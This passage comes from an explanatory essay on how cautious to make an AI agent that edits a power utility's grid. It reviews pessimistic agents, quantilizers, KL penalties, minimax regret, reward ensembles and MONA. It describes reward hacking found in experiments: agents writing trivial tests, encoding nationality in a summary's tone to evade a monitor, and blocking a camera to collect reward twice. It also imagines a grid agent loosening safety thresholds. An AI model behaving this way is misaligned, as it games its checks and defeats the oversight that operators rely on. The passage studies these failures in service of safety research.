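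The lake problem also shows why the first step matters. Both strategies included plans to learn and cut back, but when the threshold was low, Strategy A crossed it before it could cut back. A developer that starts by giving an agent access to a whole codebase could make the same mistake, even with careful plans to monitor the results. Starting with a small set of edits and widening access slowly is closer to Strategy G.

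Like any adaptive strategy, this works only if a warning comes before the harm. In the lake model, the town's measurements become more accurate near the threshold. The ENGS 199.20 exercise limits the measurement error even far from the threshold, so the town in that exercise can learn from a safe distance. A water agency that checks supply and demand every five years can also see a shortage developing. An AI agent may give no comparable warning. The lake's threshold is also fixed, whereas a new model or tool could change the point at which an agent begins to cause harm.

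The planners also knew what to model. Water levels, rainfall and phosphorus have physical limits, and the Waas model was derived from more detailed, validated models. To allow for uncertainty in dike strength and flood damage, the researchers varied the standard values by 10 percent in either direction. Nobody has a validated model of how a coding agent causes a blackout, and a 10 percent range would be far too narrow for a frequency that may be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. If a model leaves out the way a catastrophe would happen, all the decision rules can lead to the same option and that option can still fail.

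People at the utility may also disagree about what the model is for. An engineer might want it to show how to clear the maintenance backlog, while a regulator might want to know whether any agent should have access to the grid. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews with Quantitative Decision Support* (2020) points out that most risk analysis tools compare choices within a single framing, and addresses such disputes by applying RDM to a new version of the lake model. The engineer and the regulator would need separate measures of success before either could learn much from the other's results.

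## Mathematical results on agents designed to be conservative

The water and climate planners tested their options in models, but the utility has no such models for its agent. Some researchers have instead designed agents that act cautiously, and have proved limits on what those agents will do. Some of these limits cover failures that nobody has thought of. The utility would still have to decide how cautious to make the agent, and the proofs rest on assumptions that a real grid agent may not meet.

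### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent starts with a prior over a set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any action. The agent updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

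min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν),

where M(β) is the set of models it kept and V(π, ν) is the expected reward from policy π if model ν is true.

Suppose the grid agent is considering a new kind of edit and has three models, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The new edit is worth 0.9 under the first model, 0.7 under the second and 0 under the third, while a routine edit is worth 0.5 under all three. An agent that maximized expected reward would make the new edit, which is worth 0.75 on average. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent keeps only the two likeliest models and also makes the new edit, because it is worth at least 0.7 under both. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps all three models and makes the routine edit.

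The agent can find out whether the third model is right by deferring to its mentor. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy according to its current beliefs, then calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. When an engineer makes the new edit and nothing goes wrong, the third model loses its probability and the agent becomes willing to make similar edits.

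Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The utility can't use these results to work out how many years its engineers would have to keep supervising. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general bound on the agent's losses is possible, because some environments contain traps that an agent can never leave. They mention a bound by Kosoy for a narrower case, with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one.

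Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages reward hacking. Suppose an agent's observations fit two models. In one, its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard, and in the other, its reward is how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values seizing the keyboard no more highly than it would if it used only the second model. That value would be low, because the operators would presumably be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter say that reassuring arguments like this one need more rigor than worrying ones.

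### The theorem on unprecedented events

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E, at any point in its existence, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof also uses an altered model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c is the altered model's prior probability divided by w.

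As long as the agent keeps the altered model in its set, any policy that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The altered model and the true model make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can make the altered model less likely relative to the true one. Misleading observations can lower the true model's probability, but they are unlikely to lower it far. So if β is close enough to 1, the altered model will probably stay in the set as long as E hasn't happened.

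The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models and the mentor's real policy to be among its guesses about the mentor. The agent must also consider every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must fit within similar, somewhat stricter limits. True rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The developer doesn't have to define E or recognize it when it happens, but the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing it.

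These requirements conflict. If Cohen and Hutter include practically every computable model, the true world is almost certain to be in the set, but nobody can do the calculations with a set that large. They say the agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models, and a very simple set is unlikely to contain an accurate model of a power grid. They hope that approximations will keep some of the guarantee.

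The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. If β is high enough to prevent the first blackout, it may also prevent the first use of a much better way to balance the grid, unless an engineer tries it first. And once something has happened, the theorem no longer limits how often the agent does it. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. That improves on the mentor, but if engineers safely make an edit once a year, it could be dangerous for an agent to make it every day.

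### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how often an agent takes each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design. The agent starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the edits engineers might make, weighted by how likely the engineers are to make each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches zero it takes the highest-scoring action they might take.

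*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the property that makes quantilization safe. If action a has probability D(a) under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose the scores of the engineers' possible edits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One edit in 100,000 would cause a blackout that does 10,000 units of harm, which the score does not include. The engineers' expected hidden loss is then 0.1 units per edit.

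| q | Average score | Highest chance of a blackout per edit | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 89.5 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 adds 45 points to the average score, but reducing it again to 0.01 adds only 4.5, while the largest possible loss grows tenfold each time. The loss reaches this maximum if all the dangerous edits are among the highest-scoring ones. The utility can't dismiss that case, because loosening a safety threshold is dangerous and also raises the score.

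Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on each action's probability can earn a higher score. A strategy that sometimes takes actions outside the trusted distribution has no limit on its hidden losses, because the engineers' behaviour gives no information about those actions.

This guarantee assumes that an action's hidden effects can be harmful but not beneficial. Suppose 99 out of 100 edits each have a hidden benefit of 1, such as preventing a small future fault, and the other has a hidden loss of 99. The hidden effects of the engineers' edits average zero, so their record looks harmless. But if the damaging edit has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes that edit every time. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be as large as c, the largest possible expected loss grows by (1 − q)c/q, which is 99 here. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited,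 only exact imitation has any guarantee.

A further problem arises when the agent makes many decisions in a row. Suppose engineers loosen a threshold in one edit out of ten, and a blackout requires six such edits in a row. If the engineers' edits are independent, the chance that any given six all loosen a threshold is one in a million. But if loosening a threshold always scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it every time and causes the blackout. MIRI says Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, so it doesn't seem to cover a danger that comes from several edits combined.

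The utility could apply q once to a whole maintenance plan instead of to each edit. This would restore the limit of 1/q, but the utility would need a trusted distribution over complete plans, and it would have far fewer examples of complete plans than of single edits.

### Penalizing distance from a base model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually begin with a base model and penalize the trained model for departing from it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether this protects against errors in the reward. The training maximizes

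E[U] − λ·KL(π, π₀),

where U is the reward, π is the trained policy, π₀ is the base model and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL divergence measures how different two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x.

Kwa and colleagues divide the reward into the true value V and an error X. Their results depend on whether the distribution of X is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a given size falls at least as fast as some exponential curve as that size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

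With a heavy-tailed reward distribution, a policy can earn a very large average reward while staying close to the base model. Suppose the probability that a base model answer has a reward above t is 1/t². One answer in a trillion then has a reward above a million, and the average reward of those answers is two million. A policy that gives them once in 10,000 times raises the average reward by about 200, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.002. If the probability were exp(−t) instead, gaining 200 would require a divergence of about 195. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can favor still rarer answers with larger rewards, so for any penalty weight λ there are policies whose extra reward outweighs the penalty.

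Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed and the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the base model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that the optimization achieved nothing, though the policies in the proof could be much worse under some utility functions. In the example, the policy gives certain answers 100 million times as often as the base model does, and some of those answers could be disastrous. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give them at most 100 times as often as the base model.

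The result is much more favourable when the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit, so a developer in that position would want very little conservatism. But Kwa and colleagues say real errors don't seem to be independent of true value. They also think training with heavy-tailed errors wouldn't necessarily find the bad policies in their proof.

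The shape of the error distribution's tail also matters for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues study a system that samples from a fixed distribution and keeps only samples whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of an ordinary sample, because the highest-scoring actions are mostly those with the largest errors. A very small q can therefore increase the danger and also lose the benefit of optimization.

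### Why samples may not show which tail a reward has

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a language model's answers. One was based on the small model Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The score distributions looked light-tailed except for Starling's on random strings, where one statistical plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail but another measure was consistent with a light one.

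They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best result in 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is reassuring, but a better search might find text that has a higher reward or that Llama is more likely to write.

Sampling gives even less information about the extreme tail. Suppose a reward model's errors are normally distributed except in one answer out of a million, where they come from a heavy-tailed distribution. A sample of 16,000 answers has only about a 1.6 percent chance of including any exceptions, so a developer would almost always conclude that the tail was light. The theorem about heavy tails would still apply, because a policy could make those exceptions more common. The tests also measured rewards rather than errors, and Kwa and colleagues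 acknowledge that light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them.

They note that a developer can avoid the problem by using a bounded reward. The grid agent's score is bounded if its best possible result is zero outages and a pass on every test, so no edit can earn an unlimited reward. But a bound doesn't prevent gaming, because loosening thresholds still raises the score toward its maximum while increasing a danger that the score doesn't measure.

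### Training against the largest regret

Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training against this. In one example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner. The mistake shows only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

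Ordinary training maximizes average reward over the training situations, but in practice it stops once the policy is within some tolerance ε of the best possible average. For rewards between 0 and 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if revealing situations make up at most a fraction ε of training, some policy within the tolerance still pursues the wrong goal. For example, if 1 percent of training mazes are revealing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If 90 percent of mazes are revealing after deployment, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of them, its average loss is more than 0.72. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy.

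Minimax regret avoids this because it doesn't weight situations by how often they occur. For each policy, an adversary chooses the situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the policy is trained to minimize that shortfall, called regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best average reward under any mixture of the situations considered. A perfect policy has zero regret in every situation, so a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε in each one.

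This reasoning assumes that the agent can tell which situation it is in. If two situations look identical but require different actions, some regret is unavoidable. If the adversary concentrates on those situations, training may stop improving the policy elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that case, with an extra term that can be large. Both guarantees cover only the situations the adversary can choose from, so the utility would need to be able to simulate the new substation before using the agent there.

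The adversary also depends on the reward being correct in the revealing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. This is a serious limitation for the grid agent, because its score ignores the danger of loose thresholds. The adversary would count the agent as falling short wherever loosening a threshold would raise its score, so training would teach the agent to game the score more thoroughly. Minimax regret can therefore make specification gaming worse, even though it is a defence against goal misgeneralization.

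Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that maximin can still leave the wrong goal in place when the best achievable reward is low in some situations. For example, if walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy gets zero reward there. All policies then have the same worst case, so maximin does not favor a mouse that looks for cheese over one that goes to the corner. Regret in that maze is also zero for every policy, so an adversary that maximizes regret chooses another maze. Their theorem assumes nearly perfect training, which the methods they tested in simulated mazes only sometimes achieved.

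### Whether the settings replace the missing probability

A developer can set β, q or λ without specifying a probability of catastrophe, but choosing a good value requires other information that may be just as hard to get.

For the pessimistic agent, c·w is the prior probability of the altered model. If that is one in a million and the utility accepts a 1 percent chance that the agent ever causes the event, β has to be 0.99999999. The utility can't work out this prior for an event it hasn't imagined. If the prior halves a model's probability for every extra binary digit in its program, an event that takes 100 extra digits to describe has a c of about 10⁻³⁰. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control can greatly increase w. But it can't increase c, because the two models agree until the event happens. The utility therefore has to estimate how complicated a blackout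 is to describe instead of how likely it is, and safe operation doesn't help with either estimate.

The best q for a quantilizer depends on how quickly the score rises among the trusted actions and on k, the expected hidden loss from those actions. *When to use quantilization* notes that imitation is best if the score hardly rises, and that quantilizing is worthwhile if some fairly common actions score much higher than the rest. In the example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the guaranteed value is 100(1 − q/2) − k/q, which is highest at q = √(k/50). This q is about 0.045 when k is 0.1 and about 0.14 when k is 1, so a tenfold error in k changes q by a factor of only about three.

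The utility still needs a probability to calculate k, but it is the probability that its own engineers cause a blackout, which it may be able to estimate from decades of records. If they made 300,000 independent edits without causing a blackout, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 1 in 100,000 per edit, or 1 percent a year at 1,000 edits. A utility willing to accept a risk of up to 5 percent a year could set q at 0.2, if each edit's danger doesn't depend on the others. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who have also written about quantilizers, ask how to choose the acceptable risk, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

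The comparison with engineers is useful even in a novel deployment. If edits at a new substation are more dangerous for everyone, the old figure of 1 in 100,000 no longer applies, but the agent is still at most five times as likely per edit to cause a blackout as an engineer would be there. This bound requires an accurate distribution of what engineers would do at the new site. As Carey notes, a developer usually has only samples of people's behaviour. If a program trained on those samples overestimates the probability of a dangerous edit by a factor of 1,000, the quantilizer can make that edit up to 1,000/q times as likely as it is among engineers.

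Like q, the penalty weight λ can limit how much more likely an action becomes than under the base model, provided the score is bounded. The policy that exactly maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each action's probability under the base model by exp(U/λ), where U is the action's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If scores span a range R, no action becomes more than exp(R/λ) times as likely. With a range of 100, a λ of about 43 gives the same tenfold limit as q = 0.1. No value of λ gives such a limit when the reward is heavy-tailed. In practice, training only approximates the optimal policy, and developers know much less about how often a base model would cause a catastrophe than a utility company knows about how often its engineers would.

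Minimax regret has no similar setting, but its tolerance ε determines how much risk can remain. If a blackout reduces the reward by 10,000 units, its full range, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an expected loss of 100 units in any situation, and therefore up to a 1 percent chance of a blackout. To check that a trained agent meets even this standard, the utility would have to measure how often the agent fails in the worst situation. This again requires estimating how often a rare failure occurs, though only in situations the utility can simulate.

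## Experiments on the benefits and costs of conservatism

The theorems about cautious agents assume ideal learning or nearly perfect training. Researchers have also trained real cautious systems and measured how much less they misbehaved and, in several experiments, how much performance they lost. None of the experiments involved a power grid or a catastrophe.

### Training on the situations with the most regret

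Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested regret-based training on three kinds of simulated maze. The first was the task with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish during training, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The revealing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still picked up every key wasted time.

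The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, then tested the agents on revealing mazes only. With ordinary training, the agent learned the right goal only when that share reached about 10 percent in the corner and key tasks and about 1 percent in the dish task. Below those levels, the agent did well in ordinary mazes but competently pursued the wrong goal in revealing ones.

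Regret-based training stores the mazes with the highest regret and trains on them. The simpler version can only reuse mazes that have already turned up, while a more advanced version also makes small changes to stored mazes. In the corner task, every version worked when 1 percent of the supplied mazes were revealing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. The advanced version worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, but only when a separate program solved each maze to calculate the regret exactly.

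Developers don't usually have such a program, so in practice they estimate the shortfall by subtracting the agent's current average return in a maze from the highest return it has ever achieved there. Suppose a mouse could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. Its true shortfall is two chests, but the estimate is zero, so training neglects the maze. Something like this happened in the key task, where chests were scarce in the revealing mazes and the agent rarely got a high score by luck. In that task, the advanced version with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. The utility would face the same problem, since nobody knows the best result a grid agent could achieve in unfamiliar conditions.

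The reward was correct in all three tasks, so these results concern goal misgeneralization, not specification gaming.

### Scoring answers with several reward models

The experiments on reward models are closer to the utility's problem. If a language model is optimized against a reward model's scores for long enough, its answers start to get worse while the scores keep rising. One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

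Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models. The first takes the average. The second takes the lowest score, which is maximin with the five models as the states. The third penalizes disagreement:

average − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 8, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and all give a second answer 3.5. The first answer has the higher average, 4. But its lowest score is 2, and with λ at 0.5 its penalized score is 1.8, so both cautious rules choose the second answer.

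Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward and β is a positive constant. A very large β gives the average and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. The variance penalty is an approximation for values in between, with λ equal to 1/(2β). The approximation can be poor when the models disagree a lot. For the first answer above, the full formula with β = 1 gives about 3.0, while the variance penalty gives 1.8, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. A developer using that penalty could be more pessimistic than the worst case without intending to be.

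Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to measure true quality. In some tests, they also mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, because human raters often disagree. When the system chose the answer with the highest combined score from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality score over a typical single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Both cautious rules prevented the late decline in quality, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy.

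Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the base model. This combination did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop the decline, and this significantly reduced performance. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that training and running an ensemble of reward models takes extra memory and computation.

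*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results with real human preferences. It compares ensembles whose members shared their initial training with ensembles whose members were trained separately from the start. In one test, a system wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best. A larger reward model then judged whether the chosen summary was better than one from the original system. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and 90 percent with one whose members were trained separately.

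Even in the fully separate ensembles, the members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the human data. Training a summarizer for general quality doubled the length of its summaries. Training one for factual accuracy made the summaries shorter and removed numbers, which reduced the chance of getting a number wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so they could not be detected from the lowest score or from disagreement among the members.

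Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the lowest-score rule generally did worse than the alternatives, while averaging was usually the best or close to it. Their results may differ from the earlier study's partly because they chose from at most 64 answers instead of 12,500. A less thorough search for high scores leaves less reward hacking for a cautious rule to prevent.

Maximin over an ensemble guards only against the worst case its members predict, so it can fail when they are all wrong together. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has the same weakness when its set of probabilities is badly chosen. If five models scored the edits made by an electric utility's agent, and all had learned from records in which fewer outages meant a better grid, they might all approve edits that loosened safety thresholds.

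### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Later work has looked for other signs that a score is unreliable. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and uses the estimate during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces the reward when simulated human raters disagree. Disagreement between models or between raters does not reveal a mistake they all share.

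In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalize unusual answers. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. This adds roughly as much computation as scoring each answer a second time.

A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and one was chosen. Choosing by the reward model alone worked well at first, but accuracy fell as the number of answers grew, because more of them were wrong answers that the reward model scored too highly. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the other two tests show how well the method worked on unfamiliar material.

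| Test | Reward model alone, best number of answers | Reward model alone, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered all the accuracy lost to overoptimization and a little more. But generating fewer answers, a simpler precaution, would have achieved most of that gain. A developer who stopped at the best number of answers would have reached 79.3 percent accuracy without any penalty, though finding that number requires knowing which answers are correct.

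On the unfamiliar tests, the reward model with the penalty did worse at 512 answers than the reward model alone did at its best number of answers. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better than either. The reward model was apparently so unreliable on these tests that the penalty's partial correction wasn't enough.

In a separate comparison on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. Accuracy at 512 answers was 71.2 percent at a weight of 0 and peaked at 81.0 percent at a weight of 0.8. At a weight of 1, where the reward model no longer had any influence, accuracy was 79.8 percent.

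At the same weight, a less informative penalty protected less against reward hacking and lowered the best accuracy more, because it was worse at identifying which answers to penalize. When the network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy at 512 answers never rose above 74.9 percent, and at full weight the best accuracy at any number of answers fell from 78.9 to 77.0 percent.

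### When more caution makes things worse

Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 result by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. This can happen when an agent thinks that every action might end in disaster. The worst cases are then all alike, and the agent has no reason to prefer a sensible action to a foolish one. Similarly, maximin could not rank many of Adelaide's water plans against each other because they all scored zero in the worst scenario.

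Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a different problem, in which more conservative initial training was followed by more reward gaming. They trained three versions of a language model on human preferences, with different penalties for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and compared its scores with its accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of gaming adds up the periods in which the score, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy. It came to 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

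This is weak evidence that conservative training causes gaming later. Three results fall in any particular order by chance one time in six, so the order alone can't be statistically significant, although the paper reports that it is. The researchers' explanation is that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve honestly. But the three versions had almost the same variety at the start of the second phase, and the most conservative one then became slightly more varied. The second phase also used a stronger penalty for the more conservative versions, so the first phase wasn't the only difference between them.

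The measure also looks unstable. It ignores periods when accuracy was ahead of the score, and in the least conservative version that gap reached about three million times the starting value. A number that large probably comes from dividing by a starting score close to zero.

The idea still deserves a better test, because developers often keep training a model after its first release. If the utility's supplier did this, the utility would need to repeat its own tests rather than rely on how cautious the original model was.

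### Rewarding one step at a time

Some reward hacking takes several steps, such as weakening a test and later passing it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) tries to remove the incentive for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the method in the paper, rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only the steps that make sense to the overseer, so the agent gains nothing from setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

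In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The myopic version had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

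In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The myopic agent didn't do this, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

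The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded open mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment shows the trade-off most clearly. In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task after one block, but the agent could obstruct the camera with another block and then earn the reward twice. When the agent planned only one step ahead and the overseer's approval was accurate, it did the task properly. When it planned far enough ahead, it obstructed the camera. If the approval was inaccurate, planning one step ahead could leave the agent unable to do the task at all, but an intermediate planning horizon still gave good results without cheating.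 This is a small experimental example of the middle setting that Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law predicts, though the researchers could find it only because they knew what cheating looked like.

The method doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. It also stops working if the overseer bases approval on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to it.

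Under this method, the utility's engineers would have to judge each edit before seeing whether outages fell. An agent would then gain nothing from editing the simulator unless the engineers thought the edit was useful. It could still learn to loosen thresholds if they mistakenly thought that was harmless. The utility would also lose any good idea whose value its engineers couldn't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compare such ideas to a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They consider today's risks limited, so they don't recommend the method for current systems and suggest better monitoring first.

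### From mild failures to catastrophes

The failures in these experiments were common and did little harm. A few hundred examples are enough to show that an ensemble reduces bad summaries, but the utility wants to know whether a precaution makes a very rare event even rarer, and testing that could take hundreds of thousands of realistic trials.

A precaution may also reduce mild and catastrophic failures by different amounts. Suppose an ensemble catches 90 percent of gamed edits and misses the 10 percent that fool every member. If the missed edits include those that loosen thresholds, the risk of a blackout hardly changes even though the gaming rate falls tenfold. The ensemble may even do harm if the engineers respond to the lower rate by checking less.

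A restricted agent loses some usefulness every day, so this loss is much easier to measure than the reduction in catastrophic risk. If the agent completed about 83 percent of its jobs, a trial of 1,000 jobs with a restriction and 1,000 without it would usually be enough to detect a fall of five percentage points. The utility should run that trial itself, since the usefulness an agent loses on school maths problems or in small mazes is a poor guide to what it would lose on a power grid. In the continuous model of conservatism, the trial would give the utility a good estimate of k, the usefulness lost per unit of restriction, but would leave a, the rate at which restriction reduces catastrophic risk, almost as uncertain as before.

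### Limiting optimization everywhere

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say they don't expect it to be worthwhile to limit optimization uniformly, holding a system back to the same degree in everything it does. Their plan relies more on better human oversight, monitoring and control over what a system can access.

The experiments on reward models give this view some support. When Coste and colleagues relied only on a penalty for moving away from the base model, the penalty had to be large enough to hurt performance. When the ensemble also lowered the scores of doubtful answers, a penalty one-twentieth the size was enough. Yu and colleagues likewise criticize an earlier method that kept the whole distribution of answers close to the original, because it also ruled out unusual answers that were better.

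But a targeted precaution works only if the problem is detected. The ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests did not flag lists and long summaries as problems. A uniform limit restrains such habits even if nobody notices them, which is its main advantage when the list of possible failures is incomplete. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends using both kinds of measure, arguing that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward and that an adjusted reward doesn't withstand very strong optimization.

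Whether conservatism is worthwhile also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Farquhar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the DeepMind plan, wrote in early 2025 that people could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models found a new way to exploit one of its systems within days of a patch. The exploit wasn't catastrophic, but it makes patching look less dependable.

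Closing the obvious loopholes in Thaman's benchmark cut gaming by 88 percent and reduced completed work by about half a percent, if at all. In the utility's invented decision, the unrestricted agent is worth 100 units and a blackout is a loss of 10,000. If catastrophic risk fell by the same proportion as gaming, a measure like this would be worthwhile for the utility whenever the probability of a blackout was above about 1 in 18,000. The broader restrictions in the utility's example are worthwhile only above about 1 in 450.

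If the utility closed the loopholes first, the broader restrictions would have less risk left to remove, so they would be worth adding only if the original probability was above about 1 in 55. But if the loopholes it closed didn't include the route to a blackout, the threshold would still be 1 in 450.
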